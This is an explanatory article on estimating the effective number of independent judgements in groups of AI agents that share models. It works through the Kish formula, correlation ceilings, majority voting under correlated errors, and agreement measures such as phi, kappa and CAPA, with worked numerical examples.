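# Measuring the effective number of independent agents in a population of AI model copies

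## What does it mean to count independent agents?

The effective number of independent agents measures how many separate judgements a group of AI agents contains, which can differ greatly from the number of agents in the group. For example, a company may run a thousand agents on a single AI model. Agents that share a model tend to share its knowledge, habits and mistakes, and if all thousand would go wrong on the same cases, the company has something closer to one judgement than a thousand. The basic idea behind the count comes from statisticians, ecologists and political scientists, who met the same problem with survey respondents, species and political parties long before AI agents existed.

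### Agents, copies and personas

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. An agent is one running instance of a language model, together with its instructions, that gives answers or makes decisions. The model usually has some software around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute for organisations that deploy such agents, describes the usual parts: tools the agent can call, a memory, and a channel through which its outputs become actions.

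Two agents that run on the same trained weights are copies. Copies do not always behave identically, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software then picks among them at random. The same copy, with the same instructions, can therefore give different answers to the same question. Developers add further variety with persona prompts, which give a copy a role, character or biography, such as a cautious auditor or a salesman with twenty years' experience. Reid and colleagues note that some software frameworks generate role prompts automatically from the group's shared goal. Developers can also build a mixed-model group, whose agents run on different models from one developer or several, but this costs more.

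None of this changes the nominal number, N, which is the count of agents. We have to measure whether it changes the effective number, and by how much.

### From a plain count to an effective one

The effective number of agents in a group is the number of fully independent, or fully different, agents that would give the same value of a chosen quantity as the actual group. Two agents are independent when knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The calculation comes from ecology, where Jost's *Entropy and diversity* (2006) set it out for species. The method is to calculate a diversity index for the real community, then solve for D, the number of equally common species that would give the same index value. For agents, n independent agents take the place of the D equally common species.

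Suppose ten agents receive the same items (questions or cases), all equally hard, and each agent answers 80% of them correctly. One way to define their effective number is as the number of independent agents that would have the same chance of all missing an item. If the ten always agree, they all miss one item in five, as a single agent would, so their effective number is one. If they answer independently, the chance that all ten miss an item is (1/5)^10, or about one in ten million, and their effective number is ten. If all ten miss one item in 125, their effective number by this measure is three, because three independent agents would all miss an item with probability 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125.

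The effective number of agents depends on the quantity used to measure it, so the same group can have several correct values. Suppose that seven of the ten agents are copies of one model and three are copies of another, that each agent is right on 80% of items, that copies of one model always agree, and that the two models err independently. All ten agents miss an item only when both models do, which happens on one item in 25, as it would for two independent agents. By this measure the effective number is two. If the group decides by majority vote, the seven always outvote the three, so the vote is right exactly as often as a single agent and the effective number is one. A third measure is how much the share of right answers varies from item to item. The variance of that share is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for one agent and 0.16/n for n independent agents. For the seven and three it is 0.16 × (0.7²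 + 0.3²), or about 0.093, which corresponds to 1.72 agents.

The idea of an effective number has a history in three fields. In survey research, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the ratio between the variance of an estimate from a complex sample and the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. People from one village or household resemble each other, so a thousand interviews in clusters may estimate an average no more precisely than 500 interviews with random individuals. The design effect is then two and the effective sample size 500. The UN Statistics Division, in its guidance on survey samples, stresses that the design effect differs between estimates within a single survey. The Kish formula, N / (1 + (N − 1) × mean correlation), gives the effective number of correlated observations. Its denominator is the factor that Kish and colleagues (1975), in *Sampling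 Errors for Fertility Surveys*, used for the variance of a sum of correlated variables. In ecology, MacArthur wrote of an "effective number of species" in 1965, and Hill, in *Diversity and Evenness* (1973), proposed a continuum of such numbers, which differ in how much they count rarer species. In political science, Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, wanted a count that reflected the relative size of parties, since Mexico, with one party much larger than the rest, looked to them like a one-and-a-half-party system. Their number, which they calculated for 142 elections in 15 West European countries, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of votes or seats. For two parties with 70 and 30 per cent it is 1.72, by the same arithmetic as for the seven and three copies above.

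Diversity indices are converted to an effective number of species, parties or agents because ratios of the raw indices can be misleading. Jost points out that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, yet its Shannon entropy, the most common index in ecology, is only 4 rather than 3. In one South American rain forest, the fruit-feeding butterflies of the canopy differ sharply from those of the understorey. The raw index for the average layer is still 95 per cent of the index for the whole, which most readers would take as a sign that the two layers hold much the same species. After conversion to effective numbers the figure is 59 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the layers had no species in common. A raw similarity of 0.95 between AI agents could be misread in the same way.

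Converting to a single effective number loses information about how a group is made up, though. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, an effective number of 4.14 means that a party system is "in effect" as fragmented as one with 4.14 equal parties, not that only four parties matter. A value of 3.00 can arise from three parties, or from very different line-ups of five, eight or 23. Likewise, a group of agents with an effective number of three need not contain three blocs, and the number does not identify three agents that an organisation could keep while dismissing the rest.

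### Errors, outputs and decisions

The effective number of independent AI agents usually describes variation in which items the agents get wrong, what their outputs say, or what they decide. A group can vary in one of these and be uniform in another. A bank that has ten agents assess loan applications could measure all three and learn something different from each.

Suppose each agent first predicts whether an applicant will repay. Once the loans have been repaid or defaulted on, the bank knows which predictions were wrong and can check whether the agents tended to be wrong about the same applicants. The bank can't tell this from accuracy alone, because two agents that each misjudge ten applicants out of a hundred may misjudge the same ten or ten different ones. One agent can catch the other's mistakes only if they misjudge different applicants. Error correlation is the degree to which two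 agents err on the same items. To measure it, the bank needs to know the right answers, but for many tasks that organisations would like to hand over to agents, nobody knows them in time.

Each agent also writes a memo on the applicant, and researchers can compare these memos without knowing the correct answers. They can convert each memo into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then measure the distances. The Vendi score uses such similarities to compute an effective number of different outputs. It needs only a similarity function, as *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) emphasises, whereas Hill's numbers require the outputs to be sorted into types first. But variety among memos is weak evidence of variety in judgement, because ten memos in different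 styles may all rest on the same misreading of the applicant's income.

Finally, the agents decide whether to grant the loan. There may be no right answer, because a cautious bank and a bold one can both be reasonable, but we can still compare the agents' policies. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses each available action in a situation. Comparing single decisions would mislead. If ten copies each grant a doubtful loan with a probability of 60 per cent, about six will typically approve it and four will refuse, even though all ten have the same policy.

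### Why the count matters

Many ordinary organisational checks, such as second signatures, external audits and committee votes, assume that one person's mistake will not also be the next person's. Suppose an agent that drafts contracts overlooks a dangerous clause one time in twenty, and so does the agent that reviews them. If their oversights are independent, the clause slips past both about one time in 400. If the reviewer is a copy of the drafter and overlooks exactly the same clauses, a dangerous clause still gets through one time in twenty. Real pairs of copies will presumably fall somewhere in between, and the effective number is an attempt to measure where. Reid and colleagues observe that voting among agents, or averaging their outputs, can correct individual errors, as ensembles do in machine learning.

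Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between agents. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each estimate the value of a house, with some scatter from random sampling and a shared tendency to go 3 per cent too high. Averaging their estimates removes almost all the scatter, so the result looks very precise, but it is still 3 per cent too high. Shared tendencies affect decisions in the same way. Among a thousand human loan officers, some lean towards approval and others towards refusal, and these leanings partly cancel. A lean in one model's weights moves every copy in the same direction, so a tendency that would hardly matter in a single employee shifts decisions across the whole institution.

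Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents that run on the same or similar models share blind spots and therefore fail simultaneously on the same inputs. They illustrate it with a fraud-detection system of five specialised agents, for transaction monitoring, pattern analysis, risk scoring, compliance checking and alert generation. All five are fine-tuned from one base model, meaning that they are versions of it with some additional training. Fraudsters find a scheme with a linguistic pattern that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. The fraud continues until human auditors notice the pattern. The five agents have in effect acted as one detector, and their agreement was a result of their shared blind spot.

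Copies of a model can make the same error without communicating. Reid and colleagues distinguish this failure, monoculture collapse, from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce an error by talking to each other. An organisation can prevent conformity bias by keeping the agents apart until they have answered, but this doesn't remove a blind spot that was already in the weights.

The risk is highest when every agent is an instance of the same base model. Reid and colleagues describe this as the status quo, since a single model is cheaper, easier to maintain and more predictable than a mix. Choosing different models reduces the overlap but may not remove it, because their developers often use similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar optimisation methods. A government that tests one agent thoroughly and adopts it in every department makes its systems easier to control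 but exposes all of them to any flaw the tests missed.

The evidence for this account is limited. The fraud case is a constructed example, and in July 2025 Reid and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet much data on real-world failures of agent systems. The mechanism seems plausible, but the size of its effect in any particular group is unknown until it is measured. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the embeddings of the agents' outputs, calculating the entropy of their responses, and tracking how often they disagree. They warn that all of these measures can overstate diversity when agents express the same idea in different words, and understate it when similar wording hides real differences in reasoning.

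Their proposed test of the fraud system avoids part of this difficulty because it looks at verdicts as well as wording. Investigators would give all five agents the same mix of legitimate transactions, familiar kinds of fraud and new schemes, then compare how often the agents disagree on each. Unanimity alone would be weak evidence that the agents are not independent, since five excellent detectors would also agree with one another. Stronger evidence would be some disagreement on the familiar frauds but a unanimous and confident "legitimate" on the new ones.

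## How does correlation between agents turn into an effective number?

The Kish formula follows in a few steps from the variance of an average, and its only inputs are the number of agents and the average correlation between their errors. The effective number it gives is a better guide to the accuracy of an average than to that of a majority vote, because shared errors affect the two differently.

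### Deriving the Kish formula

Suppose N agents answer each item, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every agent is right on the same share of items, p, then the variance of one agent's score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p).

The correlation between two agents' scores, ρ, is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. If each agent misses 20% of items, two independent agents both miss an item 4% of the time, and two identical agents do so 20% of the time. At a correlation of 0.4, both miss an item 10.4% of the time, which is four-tenths of the way from 4% to 20%. Researchers estimate ρ from the agents' scored answers to many items. The covariance of the two scores, a measure of how much they vary together, is ρ × p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of items each agent misses.

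The number of right answers is the sum of the N scores. The variance of a sum equals all the separate variances plus the covariance of each agent with every other agent. There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, because each agent has N − 1 partners:

variance of the sum = N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The share of right answers is this sum divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N²:

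variance of the share = p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent agents the variance of the share is p(1 − p)/n. The effective number is the n that makes the two variances equal. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.4 therefore have an effective number of 10/4.6, or 2.17. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the same derivation for one model's repeated answers to one problem.

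### The correlation ceiling

The variance of the share splits into a part that the agents have in common and a part that they don't:

variance of the share = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero while ρ stays constant. The variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, so the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, the correlation ceiling.

| Number of agents (N) | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.9 |
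|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.17 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.46 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 2.50 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2.5 | 1.11 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.1 gives a thousand agents an effective number of about ten. Adding one agent to a group of N raises the effective number by (1 − ρ) / ([1 + (N − 1)ρ] × [1 + Nρ]). At a correlation of 0.1, the second agent adds 0.82, the tenth 0.26 and the hundredth less than 0.01. The effective number reaches half its upper limit at N = (1 − ρ)/ρ, or nine agents at this correlation. These results assume that the correlation stays the same as the group grows, which may not hold in practice.

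Decision analysts knew of this problem with human experts long before. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose estimates may have dependent errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision "tend to be remarkably low". If the experts are equally precise and equally correlated, and their errors follow a normal distribution, the best way to combine their estimates is a plain average, so the Kish formula and its ceiling apply. Two economists whose forecasts correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and adding more economists like them would never bring the total above two. A 1991 note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, calls the result surprising in its subtitle.

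### Unequal correlations

In real groups, some pairs of agents are more correlated than others. Bay and Yearick show that the formula still holds if ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs, provided that every agent has the same accuracy. In the earlier group of seven copies of one model and three of another, 24 of the 45 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other 21 have a correlation of 0. The mean is 0.533, so the formula gives 1.72, the same as the earlier calculation from the variance.

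Another method divides the number of agents, N, by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of agents, with ones on the diagonal. This eigenvalue measures how much of the agents' variation follows one common pattern. It is 1 when all agents are independent and N when they are all identical, so the effective number ranges from N down to 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this method to check the Kish formula on nine models that acted as judges and got 2.16, compared with 2.18 from the formula.

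The two methods give the same number when every agent has the same total correlation with the rest of the group. Otherwise the eigenvalue method gives a lower number, because the largest eigenvalue is always at least as large as the denominator of the Kish formula. For the group with seven copies of one model and three of another, the largest eigenvalue is 7, so the effective number is 1.43 instead of the Kish formula's 1.72. Both are below two, the number of models in the group. An organisation could get an effective number of two by averaging the copies of each model and then averaging the two results, which gives each model equal weight.

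### Model families and copies

Suppose a company runs F model families with m copies of one model from each, so that N = F × m. Two copies of the same model have an error correlation of a, and two agents from different families have a lower correlation of b. Each agent then has m − 1 partners at correlation a and (F − 1)m partners at correlation b. The Kish formula becomes

n = F m / [1 + (m − 1)a + (F − 1)m b]

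Every agent has the same total correlation with the others, so the eigenvalue method gives the same answer. Turning the fraction upside down makes the effect of each kind of expansion easier to see:

1/n = b + (a − b)/F + (1 − a)/N

The term b is error that all families share, and the company cannot reduce it by adding copies or families. The term (a − b)/F is error that copies within a family share, and it shrinks only as the company adds families. Adding copies shrinks only the last term, which is error specific to each agent. With unlimited copies, the effective number approaches F / [a + (F − 1)b]. With unlimited families, it approaches 1/b, however many copies each family has. The table uses a = 0.8 and b = 0.4.

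| Families | 1 copy each | 10 copies each | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.27 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Two agents from different families have an effective number of 1.43, more than any number of copies of one model can reach. If different families made errors independently (b = 0), each new family would add the same amount to the effective number, which could then grow without limit.

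The correlation of 0.8 between copies may be too low. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. When they ran the same model several times, the median correlation between runs was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Between open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from different families, the correlation was about 0.58 to 0.60.

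Li and Hai assume that a hidden continuous score lies behind each vote, and they report the correlation between these hidden scores. The Kish formula requires the correlation between right-or-wrong scores. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a right-or-wrong correlation of only about 0.37. Putting 0.6 into the formula would give a ceiling of 1.7 effective agents instead of 2.7.

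### From an average to a vote

Bay and Yearick stress that the formula is exact for one quantity, the share of agents that are right. If a thousand agents are each right on 80% of items, with a correlation of 0.1, the share that is right varies from item to item with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, as it would for ten independent agents. For a thousand independent agents, it would be about 1.3 points. The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. However, a constant bias shared by all the agents, like the overvalued houses in the earlier example, doesn't contribute to the variance, so agents can have a high effective number and still share such a bias.

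But organisations often want a decision from their agents, and the usual method is a majority vote. The classic result on majority votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) lists its assumptions: the jurors choose between two alternatives by simple majority, each is right more than half the time, all are equally competent, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, any jury with an odd number of members, three or more, is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time.

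Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and argue that it leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) is a working paper that became a journal article in 1992. According to Kaniovski, Ladha showed that both halves of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain bound, and that larger juries can tolerate less dependence.

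The variance alone gives a bound of this kind. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a majority is at least as accurate as one agent whenever the effective number is at least p² / (p − 0.5)². For agents that are right 80% of the time, this threshold is 7.1, which a large group reaches if the mean correlation is no higher than 0.14. The bound covers the worst case, and many groups with a higher correlation also gain from voting. To guarantee near-certainty, the effective number has to grow without limit, so the correlation has to shrink as the group grows.

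A simple common-cause model shows what happens when it doesn't shrink. With probability ρ, something makes all the agents give the same answer, which is right with probability p. Otherwise they answer independently. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this model because the correlation between any two agents comes out at exactly ρ. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give the error of the majority vote:

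vote error = ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ) × (vote error of N independent agents)

The second term vanishes as the group grows and the first doesn't change. It is the probability that all the agents fail together.

This floor can greatly change claims about reliability. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, calculates that a vote among five agents with a 5% error rate cuts the error to 0.11%, and aims for 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 agents. The calculation assumes errors are independent, which the paper justifies by its use of different random seeds and sampling temperatures. With a correlation of 0.1, the common-cause model gives five agents an error of 0.6%, and no number of agents would bring it below 0.5%, or 5,000 errors per million.

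### Same correlation, different votes

Anchan and Sen caution that the floor of ρ(1 − p) belongs to this one model, because two groups can have the same accuracy and the same correlations and still differ in how often the majority is right. Kaniovski's smallest example has three voters, each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. The effective number is 2.14. These facts leave open how the errors fall across the items, and he calculates the least and most favourable arrangements. Out of 100 items:

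| Arrangement | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 55 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Most favourable | 45 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Both groups cast 75 wrong votes. In the least favourable arrangement, most of the wrong votes come in pairs, enough to outvote the third member, and the majority does worse than a single voter. In the most favourable arrangement, wrong votes come either singly, where they don't change the result, or in threes, where two would have been enough to lose the vote. That group beats three independent voters, who would be right 84% of the time. When all three members fail together, the group gets that item wrong, but this uses up errors that could have lost two votes elsewhere.

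The difference remains in large groups. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers with a shared-failure state, in which each worker errs independently but at a different rate than outside it. The same model can describe three groups of 1,001 agents, all with 80% accuracy per agent, a correlation of 0.25, and an effective number of 4.

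| Items in the shared state | Error rate in that state | Error rate on other items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 5.9% | 100% | 15% | 94% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 80% |

If agents err 40% of the time in the shared state, most of them are still right there, so the majority of a large group is right on practically every item. If they err 60% of the time, the vote fails on every item in that state, and 1,001 agents do no better than one. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule for agents whose errors are independent given their shared circumstances. In a very large group, the majority is wrong exactly as often as those circumstances push each agent's accuracy below one half. If they never do, correlation only slows the rise of the majority's accuracy toward 100% as the group grows.

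The agents' accuracy and correlation limit how often the group can be wrong. By Anchan and Sen's bound, a very large group with the figures in the table can be wrong on at most 31% of items, which is still worse than the 20% for a single agent.

Predicting how often the majority will be right requires an assumption about the shape of the dependence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the number of right votes as normally distributed, with the variance that the effective number implies. This approximation gives a majority accuracy of 93% for all three groups, which is close for the group that sometimes fails completely but far too high for the group whose agents err 60% of the time in the shared state. Li and Hai's model lets the shared influence vary along a bell curve, so most agents are always wrong on some items. With the same accuracy and correlation, it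 gives about 90% for a very large group. With the hidden correlation of 0.6 that they measured between families, even an unlimited number of agents would only reduce the error from 20% to about 14%. An organisation that has scored answers from its existing group doesn't need to choose a model for that group, because it can count how often the majority was right.

### Negative correlation

The effective number can also exceed N. Suppose two agents each miss 20 items out of 100, but never the same ones. Their correlation is −0.25, and the Kish formula gives 2 / 0.75, or 2.67. Their average varies less than that of two independent agents because whenever one is wrong, the other is right. If five agents are each wrong on a different fifth of the items, exactly four are right on every item. The share of agents that are right then has zero variance, so the effective number is infinite, and the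 majority is always right.

Because variance can't be negative, the mean correlation in a group of N agents can't fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five agents and about −0.001 for a thousand. Kaniovski explains the limit with three jurors choosing between two alternatives. If one juror is always right when another is wrong, a third can't disagree with both.

Copies that answer separately with the same instructions can't have negatively correlated errors. Bay and Yearick show that the correlation between repeated runs of one prompt is zero or positive, because the runs are interchangeable and their number has no limit. For their errors to be negatively correlated, agents would have to differ in their models, instructions or information in a way that makes one strong where another is weak.

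## How can shared mistakes be told apart from hard questions?

Two agents can be wrong on the same items because they share a flaw, or because the items are hard for almost anyone. Either cause raises the correlation that goes into the Kish formula. Replacing one of the agents helps if the cause is a shared flaw, but does little if the items are hard for every available agent.

### Five measures on one set of answers

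Suppose two agents answer ten multiple-choice items with four options each.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Agent 1 | A | B | C | D | A | B | D | A | C | D |
| Agent 2 | A | B | C | D | A | C | C | A | C | A |

Each agent is right on six items. Both are wrong on items 8, 9 and 10, and they choose the same wrong answer on items 8 and 9.

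The raw disagreement rate is the share of items on which the agents give different answers. They differ on items 6, 7 and 10, so the rate is 30%.

The both-wrong rate is also 30%. Two independent agents with 60% accuracy would both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of items.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of right-or-wrong scores, so it is the ρ in the Kish formula. It equals the both-wrong rate minus the rate expected from independent agents, divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations. Here phi is (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or 0.58.

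Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two people who sort the same cases into categories. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The agents choose the same letter on 70% of items, and they would match on 25% if each chose at random but used every letter as often as it does now. Kappa is therefore 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. Error consistency is kappa calculated from the right-or-wrong scores instead. It is 0.58 here, and it always equals phi when the two agents have the same accuracy.

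The last measure is how often the agents choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so on two of the three items they both missed, or 67%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used this measure because two accurate models agree on many items by both being right.

Ten items are far too few for a reliable measurement. If the agents had chosen different wrong answers on item 9, agreement when both are wrong would have dropped from 67% to 33%.

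### How accuracy and answer options distort the measures

The next table gives the same measures for pairs of agents whose errors are completely independent. It assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options and that each letter is correct equally often.

| Accuracy of each agent | Options per item | Disagreement | Both wrong | Phi | Kappa on letters | Agreement when both wrong |
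|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 10 | 72% | 25% | 0 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% | 1% | 0 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 19% | 1% | 0 | 0.79 | 11% |

Accurate agents rarely disagree, because they usually give the same correct answer. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean only that the agents are accurate. Kappa computed on the answer letters has the same problem. It is 0.79 for the last pair, which looks like strong agreement, although the agents' errors have nothing in common. Kappa corrects for chance using only the frequency of each letter, and the letters in a multiple-choice test are arbitrary because the examiner can shuffle the options.

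In this table, how often two agents agree when both are wrong doesn't depend on their accuracy, but it depends heavily on the number of options. With k options, two agents that choose wrong answers at random match on 1/(k − 1) of the items they both miss. Kim and colleagues therefore compared their results with a chance rate of 1/3 on a test with four options per item, and 0.127 on a test with three to ten. With two options the measure is useless, because two wrong agents must agree.

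Phi is zero for all four pairs, as it should be, but it can be distorted in other ways. If one agent is right on 90% of items and the other on 60%, phi can't exceed 0.41, even if the weaker agent misses every item the stronger one misses. Lucky guesses also lower it. Suppose two agents know the answers to the same half of the items and guess independently on the rest. Phi is 0.33 with two options, 0.60 with four and 0.82 with ten. The agents' shared ignorance is the same in each case, but they guess correctly more often when there are fewer options.

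The chance rate of 1/(k − 1) is based on the assumption that all wrong options are equally tempting, but often they are not. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. If an option would tempt most readers, two agents can choose it without sharing any particular flaw.

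Bradley reports how far two models' agreement exceeds chance as a z-score, the excess divided by its standard deviation. Z-scores grow with the number of items, so a small excess can produce a high z-score. When two models both miss 4,600 ten-option items, about the median for his pairs, agreeing on 17% of them instead of the 11% expected by chance gives a z-score of about 13.

Errors in the answer key can also create apparent shared mistakes. In Bradley's data, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on seven questions. For six of those questions, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

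### A measure that uses the agents' probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that corrects for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Phi meets only the first of these requirements. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as kappa:

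CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on an item is the sum, over all options, of the product of the two models' probabilities for that option. The average over all items is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its probabilities.

To calculate chance agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. On questions with k options, independent models would agree on the correct option with probability q₁q₂, and on a wrong one with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × 1/(k − 1). If the number of options varies, 1/(k − 1) becomes its average over the items.

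Goel and colleagues give an example with two items of two options each:

| | Correct option | Model 1's probabilities | Model 2's probabilities | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | First | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Item 2 | Second | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.56 |

The observed agreement averages 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.51, and CAPA is 0.21. Both models favour the first option each time, so both are right on item 1 and wrong on item 2. Error consistency is therefore 1, its maximum, although the models differ considerably in their confidence.

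When probabilities aren't available, researchers can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. CAPA is then 0.49 for the ten-item example, lower than the phi of 0.58 because the agents chose different wrong answers on item 10. CAPA is zero for all four pairs of independent agents in the earlier table.

CAPA still assumes that independent wrong answers spread evenly across the wrong options. It also rarely gets close to −1 for agents that always disagree. If one agent is right on 90% of two-option items and the other is right on exactly the remaining 10%, CAPA is only −0.22. Goel and colleagues suggest an adjusted formula for tasks where such opposition matters, such as judgments of preference. They developed CAPA for multiple-choice questions and regard free-text answers as an open problem. CAPA is generally not a correlation between scores, so putting it into the Kish formula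 would not give the effective number for the share of right answers.

Two identical copies can have a CAPA of 0 rather than 1. Suppose each copy gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option item. Their observed agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which is also their chance agreement, so CAPA is 0. This happens because the copies sample their answers independently and no item is harder than another. If the items differed in difficulty, CAPA would be positive.

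### Independent on each item, correlated across items

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half, and two copies answer each item separately. Their answers are independent given the item, meaning that for any one item, knowing one copy's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The table shows the expected results for 200 items.

| | Both right | Only copy 1 right | Only copy 2 right | Both wrong | Phi |
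|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy items | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 hard items | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 0 |
| All 200 items | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0.375 |

Phi is zero among both the easy items and the hard ones. Over all 200 items, each copy is 60% accurate, so two independent agents would both miss 32 items, but the copies both miss 50. Their phi is (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.24, or 0.375, and the correlation ceiling is 1/0.375, or about 2.7. If the items have two options, CAPA is also 0.375.

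The correlation arises because items differ in difficulty. If copy 1 gets an item wrong, the item is probably hard, so copy 2 is more likely to get it wrong too. For copies that answer separately, the correlation equals the variance of the success rate across items (here 0.09) divided by p(1 − p) (here 0.24).

A majority vote fails wherever most agents are wrong, as in the shared-failure states described earlier. A majority vote among many of these copies would be right on only the easy half of the items, whereas a single copy is right on 60%.

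### Splitting the correlation in two

Bay and Yearick separate these two kinds of dependence for repeated answers by one model. The between-problem correlation, ρ_b, comes from differences in difficulty. The within-problem correlation, ρ_w, is any dependence that remains between answers to the same problem. The total is

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) × ρ_w

Bay and Yearick estimated both parts from a published set of answers by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. They measured how much each problem's success rate varied between sessions and subtracted the variation that random sampling alone would cause. The within-problem correlation was about 0.0007, and the between-problem correlation was 0.402. The total correlation, measured directly, was 0.401, almost exactly what the formula gives.

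The near-zero result is expected because answers drawn separately from the same probabilities are independent given the problem. The experiment covers one small model at one sampling temperature. It doesn't apply to agents that read one another's answers, since they could influence each other and raise the within-problem correlation.

Some papers call repeated samples independent and others do not, because the samples can be independent given the item and still be strongly correlated across items. The random seeds in the Lyzr paper make the answers independent given the item, but the paper's error rate is an average over many items. Li and Hai compared runs of the same model over many items and found high correlations.

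The right sense depends on what the answers are for:

- **Estimating one model's behaviour on one case.** If a bank wants to know how often a model would approve one particular loan, a thousand separate runs count as a thousand independent observations. With an approval rate of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.
- **Estimating accuracy on a whole test.** Here the correlation across items matters. Bay and Yearick examined another collection, with 10,000 answers per problem, and found between-problem correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. For estimating the test average, the 10,000 answers to a problem were worth about two independent ones. They recommend adding problems instead of samples.
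- **Finding at least one right answer.** If software can check answers, as it can with some computer code, repeated attempts are valuable. At a success rate of 0.3, ten attempts include a right answer 97% of the time.
- **Voting or reviewing without a reliable check.** The correlation across items matters again. In the example above, both copies miss 25% of items instead of 16%.

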